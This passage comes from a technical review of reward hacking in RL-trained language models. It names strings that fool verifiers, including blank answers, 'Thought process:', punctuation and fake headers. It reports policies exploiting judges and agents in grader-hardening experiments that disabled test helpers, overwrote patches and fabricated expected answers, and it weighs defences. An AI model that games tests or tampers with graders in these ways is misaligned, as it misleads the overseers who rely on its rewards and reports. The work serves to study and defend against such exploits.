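where b is a constant and the judge accepts if F is negative. A classifier with its own output layer computes w·h + b, which is the same calculation with weights from a different source. Nothing that the judge writes later changes the result. In 1,000 ordinary prompts, the first word was always a verdict, and in 1,200 attacked ones, no judge reached a "Yes" within ten tokens unless it had begun with it.

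Zhao and colleagues call judges that answer in one word generative reward models. Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative because it outputs a direct judgment without reasoning, but that description also fits one-word judges. If one-word judges count as discriminative, that class includes some of the most easily fooled verifiers known. Llama-3-70B, for example, accepted the ten master keys 80.6% of the time on average. If they count as generative, written reasoning can't explain their failures, because they don't produce any.

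### The case for discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues tested 16 verifiers on their 13 patterns of misleading answers and highlighted six of the patterns in their main results. The table gives the highest acceptance rate on any of those six and the average over all 13.

| Verifier | Output | Sees the question | Highest of six patterns | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5B | Direct verdict | Yes | 0.4% | 0.1% |
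| xVerify, 3B | Direct verdict | Yes | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Text | No | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Text | No | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Text | Yes | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Their own fine-tuned verifier, 1.5B | Text | Yes | 35.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text | No | 77.9% | 23.7% |

xVerify does not get its low rates by rejecting everything. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, the 3B version recognised 78% of the correct ones, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. General-Verifier had the same precision and recognised somewhat more (86%), so the two are similarly accurate on real attempts but very different on misleading ones.

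They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, using it in the hybrid verifier that runs a rule checker first. At the seven checkpoints they list, up to step 550, the training reward exceeded the oracle reward by 0.0011 to 0.0036, and the gap showed no upward trend. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. At their best checkpoints, the policy trained with rules alone reached 15.3% and the policy trained with the fine-tuned generative verifier reached 17.8%. The generative verifier's training reward began to diverge from the oracle reward at about step 450.

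This is good evidence that xVerify is a sound verifier for that task, but it comes from a single run, whose clean result could be luck. The rule checker also accepted many of the correct answers before xVerify saw them, so xVerify was responsible for only part of the reward. Finally, a false positive and a false negative cancel out in the gap between the two rewards.

A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily train a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which xVerify was a far more accurate classifier than the rule-based Math-Verify library but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

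### Two explanations and how to test them

Huang and colleagues propose two reasons for the difference. One is that a generative verifier generates text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can influence that text. Their examples fit this explanation. In one, the verifier produced reasoning that justified accepting the lone opening brace. In another, it began its reasoning by copying a long string of gibberish, stopped without giving any argument, and declared the string equivalent to 2039191.

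Researchers could test this explanation by taking the reasoning a verifier writes about an ordinary wrong answer and inserting it when the same verifier judges a misleading one. If the verifier then rejects the misleading answer, its own reasoning about that answer had caused the error. More simply, they could compare the verdicts the same model gives immediately and after reasoning, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

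The other explanation concerns training. A verifier that learns only to give verdicts minimises

−log P(v | q, a*, o),

where v is the correct verdict, q the question, a* the reference and o the response. One that learns to reason first minimises

−Σ log P(cₜ | q, a*, o, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) − log P(v | q, a*, o, c),

where c is the written reasoning and cₜ its tokens. If the reasoning is 300 tokens long, the verdict contributes one term out of 301. The rest of the training goes into imitating explanations, so the verifier may learn less about which features of an answer to ignore. A direct test would train two verifiers from the same base model on the same labelled answers, one on verdicts alone and one on reasoning and verdicts, and attack both with the same template.

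Existing results nearly cover half of this test. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 labelled answers to reply with one word. The original model can also judge in one word, so comparing the two varies the training while keeping the base model and output format fixed. Li and colleagues measured how often at least one of the ten master keys fooled each version.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | After training on verdicts |
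|---|---|---|
| AIME | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 55.1% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject | 13.8% | 0.6% |

Training on verdicts nearly eliminated the fault without changing how the verifier produces its verdict. The two versions may have used slightly different templates, which could account for a little of the difference. The result favours the training explanation over the one about written reasoning, at least for these strings. It doesn't show that training on reasoning and verdicts together would have worked less well.

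To make the fine-tuned verifier that failed in training, Huang and colleagues had their small model judge real answers, kept about 20,000 of its explanations whose verdict matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on those. Its average acceptance of misleading answers rose from 12.3% to 18.8%. We would expect this rise if the difference in training explains the results, but the fine-tuned version was also given the question, and it was trained on far less data than Su and colleagues used.

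### Exceptions on both sides

The form of the output explains little of the variation among generative verifiers. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B are the same size and both wrote text using the same template, yet the mathematical version accepted ten times as many misleading answers on average. The mathematical version also accepted more at 7 billion parameters (22.8% against 3.7%) and at 1.5 billion (23.7% against 6.2%). The two 72B models differ far more from each other than Qwen2.5-72B does from xVerify-3B.

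Qwen2.5-72B is an imperfect counterexample, though. It did much worse on the false system messages, which are not among the six highlighted patterns. It also had the advantage of a prompt that left out the question. xVerify achieved its low rates with the question included, so the comparison probably understates xVerify's lead.

Direct verdicts have also failed in training. The Qwen2.5-72B judge in the run that led to the discovery of the master keys gave one-word verdicts, as did the Qwen3-30B judge that rewarded empty answers in half of the MATH runs. Neither judge was trained specifically for verification, so these failures suggest that direct verdicts alone don't protect a verifier, but they aren't evidence against trained verifiers like xVerify.

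Verifiers that were discriminative by any definition have also failed. Zhang and colleagues got a top-ranked scalar reward model to score gibberish above GPT-5's answers, and gradient-optimised tokens fooled a small process reward model. Policies in training have exploited several process reward models, including one that had resisted gradient attacks. The scalar models' training also focused on the judgment itself, since their loss depends only on the scores of two responses, but it evidently did not teach them to ignore text unlike anything in their training data.

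These failures are not directly comparable with xVerify's success, because xVerify only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference, while a scalar reward model has no reference and has to judge the quality of a whole response. The reward models also faced much stronger attacks than those on a fixed list. Huang and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well xVerify would resist an attacker that could see its scores and adapt.

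Some discriminative verifiers mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one calibration test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Both rates depend on the threshold for accepting an answer, which a developer can adjust on any verifier that produces a number. A one-word judge also produces a number, F, and could accept only when F is well below zero. A verifier that reasons first has no equally simple score for the whole judgment, because the strength of its final "Yes" depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

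### Conflicting results on General-Verifier and Omni-Judge

Papers disagree most clearly about how good General-Verifier is. Their results for Omni-Judge, a verifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, conflict in a similar way.

| Test | General-Verifier | Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blank response on MATH (Zhao and colleagues) | 66.8% | 49.4% |
| Ten master keys on MATH, average (Zhao and colleagues) | 13.8% | 23.4% |
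| At least one of the same keys on MATH (Li and colleagues) | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| At least one discovered string on MATH (Li and colleagues) | 0.00% | 99.41% |
| Training runs (Li and colleagues) | Collapse in 5 of 5 | No collapse |

The second and third rows use the same keys, but the third uses a more generous count. If a blank response passes on 66.8% of questions, at least one of the ten keys must pass on at least that share. The two studies therefore can't both be describing the same verifier under the same conditions.

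The difference in denominators does not explain the conflict. Li and colleagues exclude questions the judge had already gotten wrong, which could lower the rate. But their smallest denominator is 887 questions, on AIME, which had only about 1,000 problems in the years covered, so they can have excluded few. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepts "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems, so most of the remaining questions should still have been vulnerable.

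More likely, the studies read the verdict differently. They agree closely on the verifier by Su and colleagues and on Master-RM, which reply in one word, but disagree on General-Verifier and Omni-Judge, which write something before the verdict. The template that Li and colleagues used tells General-Verifier to reason step by step and end with "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No", but their standard evaluation settings stop the output after five tokens. If that limit applied to General-Verifier, it would usually have had no room to reason, and a response with no verdict may have counted as a rejection. This conjecture can't apply to their test with handwritten imitations of the template, because General-Verifier accepted 99% of correct answers there. Its FPR in that test was 32%.

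Given other evidence, the near-zero rates are the least credible results for General-Verifier. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted 5.9% of single symbols, 18.1% of gibberish and 28.5% of explanations that simply assert the answer is correct. The rate for single symbols is close to the 1.3% to 8.3% that Zhao and colleagues measured for a full stop, a comma and a colon on MATH.

The training runs by Li and colleagues are also consistent with the high rates. They replaced their Qwen3-30B judge with General-Verifier for five runs, and in each one about half of the 8,000 outputs were wrong answers that it accepted. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it, although its template includes an instruction not to solve the question. The results of the fixed tests are consistent with this behavior. On MATH, the verifier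 accepted a blank response 66.8% of the time and "Thought process:" 55.2%, but a full stop only 1.3% and "Solution" 0.6%. A blank or an unfinished opener leaves room for the verifier to continue, while a full stop may be treated as an answer that it can compare and reject.

The totals alone don't show that the policy learned this exploit. A small policy may have produced many unfinished solutions from the start. In that case, the verifier's FPR was high throughout and the policy had little reason to improve.

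Huang and colleagues had much better results with the same verifier. When they used General-Verifier after a rule checker, their 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. On a second mathematics dataset, the scores were 60.6% and 58.7%. These scores come from the best checkpoints, so performance could have collapsed later, but the hacking Huang and colleagues describe involved a different verifier, which they had fine-tuned themselves.

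Two differences between the studies could explain why General-Verifier helped in one and failed in the other. Huang and colleagues passed it only the extracted final answer, so it had no unfinished solution to complete. Their policy could also write up to 8,192 tokens per response, so its responses were probably cut off less often. The rule checker that ran before General-Verifier would not have helped, because it cannot overrule General-Verifier.

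For Omni-Judge, the training runs support the low rates instead. If it had accepted blank responses on about half of the MATH questions, a policy that answered about 15% correctly would have earned far more reward by writing nothing, as the policies trained against Qwen3-30B learned to do. Li and colleagues report that Omni-Judge rejected the empty responses this policy produced. So it seems that Omni-Judge behaved differently in their set-up than in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and that the rates don't differ only because the two groups counted differently.

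Omni-Judge's template may explain this. The judge is meant to write a report that first extracts the student's final answer, then gives TRUE or FALSE, and then justifies the verdict. If it writes the whole report, it may copy the reference into the space for the student's answer and then find that the two match. This mistake can't occur when the tester reads TRUE or FALSE directly. A verifier's name is therefore little guide to its robustness without the template, the output limit and the rule for reading the verdict.

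### Does written reasoning help?

If written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate, judges that reason at length should be easier to fool. The results of Huang and colleagues allow a rough test because they include two groups of models built from the same Qwen base models. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Distill models on long worked solutions, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned models reason more briefly. All eight models in the table used the template without the question.

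| Size and base | Average of 13 patterns, brief → long | Single symbols, brief → long | Gibberish, brief → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math | 23.7% → 12.3% | 44.4% → 23.6% | 5.5% → 20.8% |
| 7B, Qwen2.5-Math | 22.8% → 8.6% | 29.7% → 22.7% | 9.8% → 1.1% |
| 14B, Qwen2.5 | 2.2% → 1.6% | 0.9% → 4.5% | 0.0% → 2.3% |
| 32B, Qwen2.5 | 2.6% → 1.8% | 2.1% → 7.0% | 0.0% → 4.3% |

The models that reason at length accepted fewer misleading answers on average at every size, which is the opposite of what the explanation about written reasoning predicts. But the results for single symbols and gibberish are a better guide to training than the average, because those are the two patterns that a policy found by itself. At 14B and 32B, the models that reason at length accepted both patterns more often. The models also differ in their training data and decoding settings, so the length of the reasoning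 may not be the cause of these differences.

Asking an ordinary judge to reason gave equally mixed results in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Reasoning can expose a false claim, but the judge may also solve the question itself and credit the response with that solution.

In open-ended tasks, reasoning judges have a clearer advantage. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reasoning judges produced significantly better policies, as scored by a more trusted "gold" judge. This is evidently the study by Liu and colleagues in which policies learned to fool the gold judge. The result held only when the reasoning judge learned from the gold judge's own written reasoning and used high reasoning effort.

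That first condition makes the advantage hard to interpret, because a judge that learns to imitate the gold judge's reasoning is likely to inherit its mistakes. If the gold judge overrates answers that cite an invented guideline, and the other judge imitates it perfectly, a policy that learns to invent guidelines will raise both scores equally, and comparing the scores will show no hacking. A closer imitation therefore makes the gold judge less useful for detecting hacking by the policy.

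*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that, given enough training, even a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Since the policy fooled at least two different models, imitation of one gold judge cannot fully explain its success. Strong judges may share a bias toward certain kinds of text.

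When policies exploited the judges that gave no written reasoning, the exploitation showed up in the gold judge's scores. A developer who switched to a reasoning judge would lose that warning. This could be because the policy had improved, or because it had learned to write answers that both judges wrongly score highly.

Reward models that are more accurate on a benchmark do not reliably produce better policies in open-ended tasks, either. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that worked through a checklist for each response. It was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, but the policies trained with it were better. A checklist breaks the judgment into narrower questions, which may make the score depend less on a response's general style, though the checklist can still omit important criteria.

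## Trials of defences

Even the more robust kinds of verifier have faults, so researchers have also tried to fix them or limit the harm they do. Some retrain a verifier on the attacks that fool it, some combine several verifiers or rewrite a grader's code, and others change how the policy learns from a reward that is sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi's survey found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Most of the other evidence comes from fixed sets of answers.

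Results on a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. A judge trained on known bad strings will usually reject them, but a policy keeps sampling during training and can learn to produce others that the repaired judge still accepts. The most informative tests therefore attack the verifier again after the repair.

### Retraining a judge on truncated answers

To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 bad answers to the 160,000 labelled examples that Su and colleagues had used for their verifier. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B" and contains no mathematics. None of the sentences matched any of the ten master keys, so the keys remained a fair test.

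The 7-billion-parameter version accepted no master key on the multi-subject questions. On NaturalReasoning, it accepted a colon 2.9% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted a comma 5.1% of the time. The added negatives did not make the smaller version too strict, since its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90.

Ordinary training on verdicts accounted for most of this reduction. The verifier by Su and colleagues has the same base model and differs only in being trained without the 20,000 truncated answers, and it accepted the keys on 0.1% of multi-subject questions. Adding the truncated answers made more difference on NaturalReasoning, where it cut acceptance of a blank response from 11.5% to 0.1% and of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%. Training on whole sentences therefore also reduced acceptance of blanks and punctuation.

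Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed sets. Master-RM also resisted most of the strings from AdvJudge-Zero, but those came from searches on other models, so we don't know what a search aimed at Master-RM would find.

### Why variety mattered more than volume

Li and colleagues used the strings from their searches as training data. They fine-tuned each judge for one pass over 10,000 examples, changing only a small set of added weights. Half the examples were correct answers in messy formats. The other half, all labelled "No", were attack strings, ordinary wrong answers, and attack strings inside plausible solutions. They trained each judge on strings from models of its own family and tested it on strings from other families.

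Simple random sampling of the strings was enough for Qwen3-30B, reducing the share of questions on which at least one unfamiliar string passed from 98.3% to 0.4%. The same method did not help the Llama-based Omni-Judge, whose rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%.

Omni-Judge's training pool explains much of this. Its 265 strings fall into nine kinds, but 130 are short pieces of ordinary text and 100 imitate the header of a chat turn. Five kinds have only two strings each. One of these imitates a "Reference Answer" heading, and similar strings caused 99% of the remaining failures on the multi-subject questions. Under random sampling, a kind with two strings makes up less than 1% of the attack strings used in training. Li and colleagues then sampled every kind equally often, which raised the share of each two-string kind to 11%. The rate fell to 10.0% with the same 265 strings.

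The number of strings was also varied. The false positive rate (FPR) in the table is the share of questions on which at least one of 572 unfamiliar strings passed.

| Strings used to retrain Omni-Judge | Number | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across kinds | 5 | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Spread across kinds | 10 | 4.0% | 100% |
| Spread across kinds | 20 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Spread across kinds | 50 | 99.9% | 100% |
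| The ten that had fooled the most questions | 10 | 98.2% | 100% |
| Ten handwritten master keys | 10 | 15.0% | 100% |
| Whole pool, random sampling | 265 | 32.3% | 100% |
| Whole pool, every kind equally often | 265 | 10.0% | 100% |

Retraining on five strings made the judge too strict, and it rejected a sixth of the correct answers. The two sets of ten strings from the search provide the clearest evidence that variety helps. Retraining on ten varied strings left a false positive rate of 4.0%, while retraining on the ten individually strongest strings left a rate of 98.2%, far worse than without retraining.

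Li and colleagues also attribute the failure with 50 strings to a lack of variety, because 41 of the 50 came from two kinds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest kinds make up an even larger share of the full pool (87%, against 82%), and random sampling from that pool still gave a rate of 32.3%. Each row for 5 to 50 strings comes from one training run, and this sort of rate can jump if a single string starts to work on every question. Both judges that failed still rejected about 99% of attacks like those in their training data. They had probably learned to recognise the surface features of those strings and to accept responses without those features.

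The nine kinds come from handwritten rules about such surface features. When Li and colleagues sorted the strings with clustering algorithms instead, the FPR was 96% to 99%. The method therefore depends on someone finding a useful classification, and it offers no particular protection against attacks outside that classification.

New searches against the retrained judges found no successful attack among 50 candidates for Omni-Judge and 807 for Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, because searching that judge directly had produced few real attacks even before retraining. A harder test used 3,954 new strings from two other models. At least one string passed on 12.3% of questions for the version trained on every kind equally, compared with 31% for the version trained with random sampling.

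### The retrained judge in training

Li and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning runs with the retrained Qwen3-30B as the judge, again with ten seeds. The table gives the results on MATH.

| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
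| Share of all answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% |

On GSM8K, the median number of false positives fell from 86 to 17, and the number of collapsed runs fell from three to zero. Across both datasets, the number of accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74. The search never produces an empty string, so retraining on some contentless responses evidently taught the judge to reject others.

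This is the best evidence that retraining a judge can prevent hacking, but it is not conclusive. None of the 20 runs collapsed, but the true collapse rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. In two of the MATH runs, the policy still ended up writing very short answers. The policy also had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find other ways to fool the judge.

These runs also don't show whether variety matters, because their judge was trained on randomly sampled strings. Li and colleagues tried to compare the two recipes in training with Omni-Judge, but the policy didn't exploit even the original judge.

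### Retraining reward models

Bukharin and colleagues used successful Adv-RM attacks on reward models to make new preference pairs, each with an attack as the rejected response and an ordinary response that scored above average as the preferred one. The attack succeeded so reliably that they did not pay people to check the labels. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

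In ordinary training against these reward models, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. Its peak quality rose only slightly in the simulated setting, so the main benefit was stability. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the attacks. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, mostly to train the two attackers.

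Bukharin and colleagues attacked the repaired model again, but they used the same method, so a fault that the target shares with the second reward model remains after every round.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training an attacker. Their method, REFORM, steers a language model as it writes. To find a bad response that the reward model overrates, they start with a model trained on reversed preferences, so that its responses are bad. At each position i, they take the k most likely next tokens and choose the one that maximises

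r(x, y₁…yᵢ) + α log π⁻(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁),

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π⁻ the model with reversed preferences and α a weight that keeps the text fluent. A mirror-image search finds good responses that the reward model underrates. They apply both searches to 5% of the training pairs and add the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking.

On one dataset, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, an earlier method that pairs prompts with responses to other prompts, needed 340,296. The retrained models held up better on average when Pathmanathan and Huang padded responses or repeated, capitalised or misspelled harmful words, but they did not improve against capitalisation. Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement in robustness at 35% to 45% in the version they published at ACL in 2026. Accuracy on normal pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%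 on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by three and nine pairs out of 512.

A policy trained against the new reward model was somewhat less harmful, as rated by a Gemini model, and its text was no less readable. However, that training was stopped early, which left little time for reward hacking to appear. The four edits were also chosen in advance, so they test whether the repair works against other attacks, but not whether it works against an attacker who adapts to it.

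Tamber and colleagues tested their repairs against stronger attacks. During training, they made one small change to each response and penalised the reward model if the change raised the score. The added loss is

w × max(0, s(y′) − s(y))²,

where s is the score, y the original response, y′ the changed one and w a weight. The changes were random typing errors and word swaps, token swaps chosen with gradients, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. The combined method also perturbs the numerical representation of each token. They then searched each finished model afresh, with up to 512 steps per response. The table gives the share of rejected responses that the search managed to push above the chosen one, with the average number of steps in brackets.

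| Search method | Original reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

Training helped much less against natural-looking word swaps, which a second language model suggests to fit the context. These edits are the closest to what a policy might write. Defences against one family of attacks often did little against another. For example, training only on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the score increases they caused, but the gradient-based search still succeeded 92.0% of the time. The reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks stayed about the same (63.3% before and 62.9% after).

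They also trained 8-billion-parameter policies against both kinds of reward model. The policy trained with the repaired model drifted less from its starting point. A Gemini model preferred its responses in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy's in 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Less drift could just mean slower learning, but the preferences suggest a real but small improvement. The Gemini model was the only judge of quality, and it may share some of the reward model's faults.

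### Combining verifiers

Hybrid verifiers, which apply rules first and then a model, mainly correct false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that the 2.3-point gain from the hybrid by Huang and colleagues required 25.7% more training time. TinyV, another hybrid, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step, but its developers did not report its false positive rate.

A hybrid verifier accepts every answer that its language model accepts, so it does not defend against exploits of that model and can even weaken the reward signal. With the two verifiers that Cai and colleagues measured, adding the language model to the rule checker would raise the false positive rate to at least 33.6%. Even if the hybrid accepted every correct answer, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would fall from 0.896 to at most 0.664.

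If both verifiers must accept an answer, an exploit has to get past both, but either one can reject a correct answer. A compromise is to limit when the weaker verifier is used. *VeriGate*, by Agrawal and colleagues, uses the process reward model (PRM) only when every answer in a group fails the exact check. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the hacking that occurred when the PRM supplied the whole reward. Exploiting the PRM can then increase the reward only on questions where all of the policy's answers fail, although those are also the questions where exploits increase it most.

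Taking a vote among several judges helps less than one might hope because judges make the same mistakes. If every pair of n judges has a correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about two effective votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3. Smarter ways of combining the votes beat a simple majority in one study and neutralised two master keys. In another, they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined judges in reinforcement learning.

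The average correlation may even understate the risk from exploits. Judges could disagree about many ordinary answers and still all accept "Thought process:", and one such string is enough for a policy to exploit them all.

Ensembles of reward models have a related problem. A common method subtracts the models' disagreement from the reward, on the assumption that they disagree about strange responses. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it for adversarial ones (−0.70). Penalising disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the policy has started to write strange text. In their experiments, retraining on attacks gave more stable training than either ensemble they tried.

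### Testing the intended property directly

A check that directly tests the intended property can close a loophole completely. The renaming verifier did this in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, and so did Rahman and colleagues' program, which rejected any text after the answer.

These checks take little compute, but each is specific to one task and often to one exploit. A policy might also adapt to them. In the train puzzles, it could list full descriptions of the eastbound trains instead of their names, and the list would still pass after the trains were renamed. Helff and colleagues' policy did not find this strategy, perhaps because the descriptions are much longer than the names.

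### Repairing graders with a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues automated the repair of graders for command-line tasks. Their procedure first moves the grader into a separate environment and copies over only the files the task is supposed to produce, so the agent can no longer edit the grader. One copy of a model then tries to earn the reward without doing the task, and another copy patches the grader against each successful attack. This repeats with the patched grader for up to 15 rounds.

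The procedure accepts a patch only if a model finds that it doesn't weaken a real requirement, known correct solutions still pass, and a fresh agent solves the task honestly.

GPT-5.6 Luna did all the attacking and patching on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Stronger models then attacked the results. The table gives the share of successful attempts with the original grader, after separation alone, and after the full procedure.

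| Attacker | Without the grader's code | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% |

A weaker model can therefore partly harden a grader against stronger ones. This worked largely because the weaker model could read the grader's code while it attacked. When Opus 5 later attacked with access to the code, it succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts if the weaker model had also had that access, and in 91.2% if it had not.

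Repeating the rounds of attack and repair also mattered. On one task, the attacking model disabled a helper function that the tests relied on. After a patch replaced the function, the model overwrote the replacement, and once that was fixed, it fabricated the expected answers. Each attack became visible only after a patch had blocked the previous one. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks before making a single repair, with the same checks on patches, Opus 5 still succeeded 83.3% of the time when it had the code.

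The checks protect honest solutions. Without any checks, Opus 5's honest solve rate fell from 93.1% to 71.2%, but under the full procedure it fell only to 91.2%. The drop was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where the honest solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

These tests were adaptive, since every attacker worked on the repaired grader, but they did not include reinforcement learning. A policy in training starts without the code and learns about the grader from the rewards it receives. Its success rate could plausibly fall anywhere between the two columns, and training would reinforce even rare successes.

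Simpler repairs can also be effective. Gupta and Joshi report that changes to the environments in Thaman's benchmark reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without affecting task success. They also report that an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks in Rajan's audit for $3.60.

### Correcting the reward and checking it with an oracle

If developers know a verifier's error rates, they can correct the reward instead of the verifier. When errors are random, replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J makes the average reward equal the true reward, where FPR is the false positive rate and J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This correction doesn't protect against an exploit, because an exploit receives the same corrected reward as any other accepted answer. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against exploitable errors.

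Another defence is to replace the verifier with a trusted oracle at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that in planted-error experiments by Egashira and colleagues, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when the oracle was used every ten steps. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

The condition e > m roughly explains this. If the verifier always accepts an exploit and the oracle always rejects it, using the oracle on one step in ten lowers the exploit's average reward only to 0.9. Using it on one step in two lowers the average to 0.5, about the level at which the policies ignored the "python" trigger. Running an oracle for half of all training takes a lot of resources, and many tasks have no such oracle.

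### Steering training away from sharp peaks

Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues propose in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, needs no oracle. It changes the objective to

maximise J_r − γ‖∇J_r‖²,

where J_r is the policy's expected reward from the verifier, ∇J_r its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and γ a weight. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward. The method estimates the penalty's effect by computing the policy gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters.

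The paper argues that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks. If two similar answers deserve similar rewards but the verifier scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a flat maximum is less likely to produce such pairs. The paper proves a version of this for continuous actions, but language models choose discrete tokens. The argument also assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, which depends on what counts as similar. For example, "84" and "85" differ by one digit, but only "84" is the correct answer to 12 × 7.

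In experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty, both with reward models and with rule-based and model-based checks of mathematics answers. In the run that trained a policy against a small Qwen judge, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge, which fits the theory.

The paper does not claim to rule out regions that are flat but wrong, and a verifier that accepts almost any response without content may have one. A fully collapsed policy is an extreme case. Once every answer is just a colon that the verifier accepts, the gradient is zero, so the penalty can act only while the policy is still collapsing.

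### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

Subtracting reward from answers that a detector flags as exploits can leave a model using exploits the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both a solution and the function that tests it. The model can cheat by making the test trivial, removing one of its constraints or substituting an easier problem. Their detector catches only trivial tests. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped writing trivial tests but removed the constraint in about 26% of its answers, which the detector did not flag.

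GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and instead controls which parameters each answer updates. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model. Unflagged answers update both sets, while answers that the detector flags as exploits update only the second, which the developers delete after training. Because flagging does not reduce the reward, the policy gains no reward by switching to exploits that the detector misses.

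Before the deletion, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards, all kinds of cheating were close to zero, and when the model was tested with no opportunity to cheat, the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. The detector was essential, because when both sets learned from every answer, deleting the second set still left cheating in about 22% of answers.

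GRAFT also trains the first set of neurons alone on a second task that offers no opportunity to cheat, in this case ordinary coding problems. To use GRAFT, developers therefore need a partial detector and a related task with a sound verifier. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model come from eight training runs on one kind of puzzle.

The puzzles also suited the method because the detector could catch the easiest exploit. The policy could already earn full reward by writing trivial tests, so training put little pressure on it to find anything else. If it mostly used an exploit that the detector never flags, both sets of neurons would learn that exploit, and deleting the second set would probably leave much of the cheating in place.

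## How to build a red-teaming suite for a reward channel

Most of these defences start from known exploits, so developers first need a way to find exploits. A red-teaming suite for a reward channel is a collection of labelled test answers (probes), automated attacks and short training runs that developers use before the main run. It should test the whole channel that the main run will use, with the same answer extraction, template, output limit and parser. Researchers probably got conflicting results on General-Verifier and Omni-Judge because they ran the same models in different channels.

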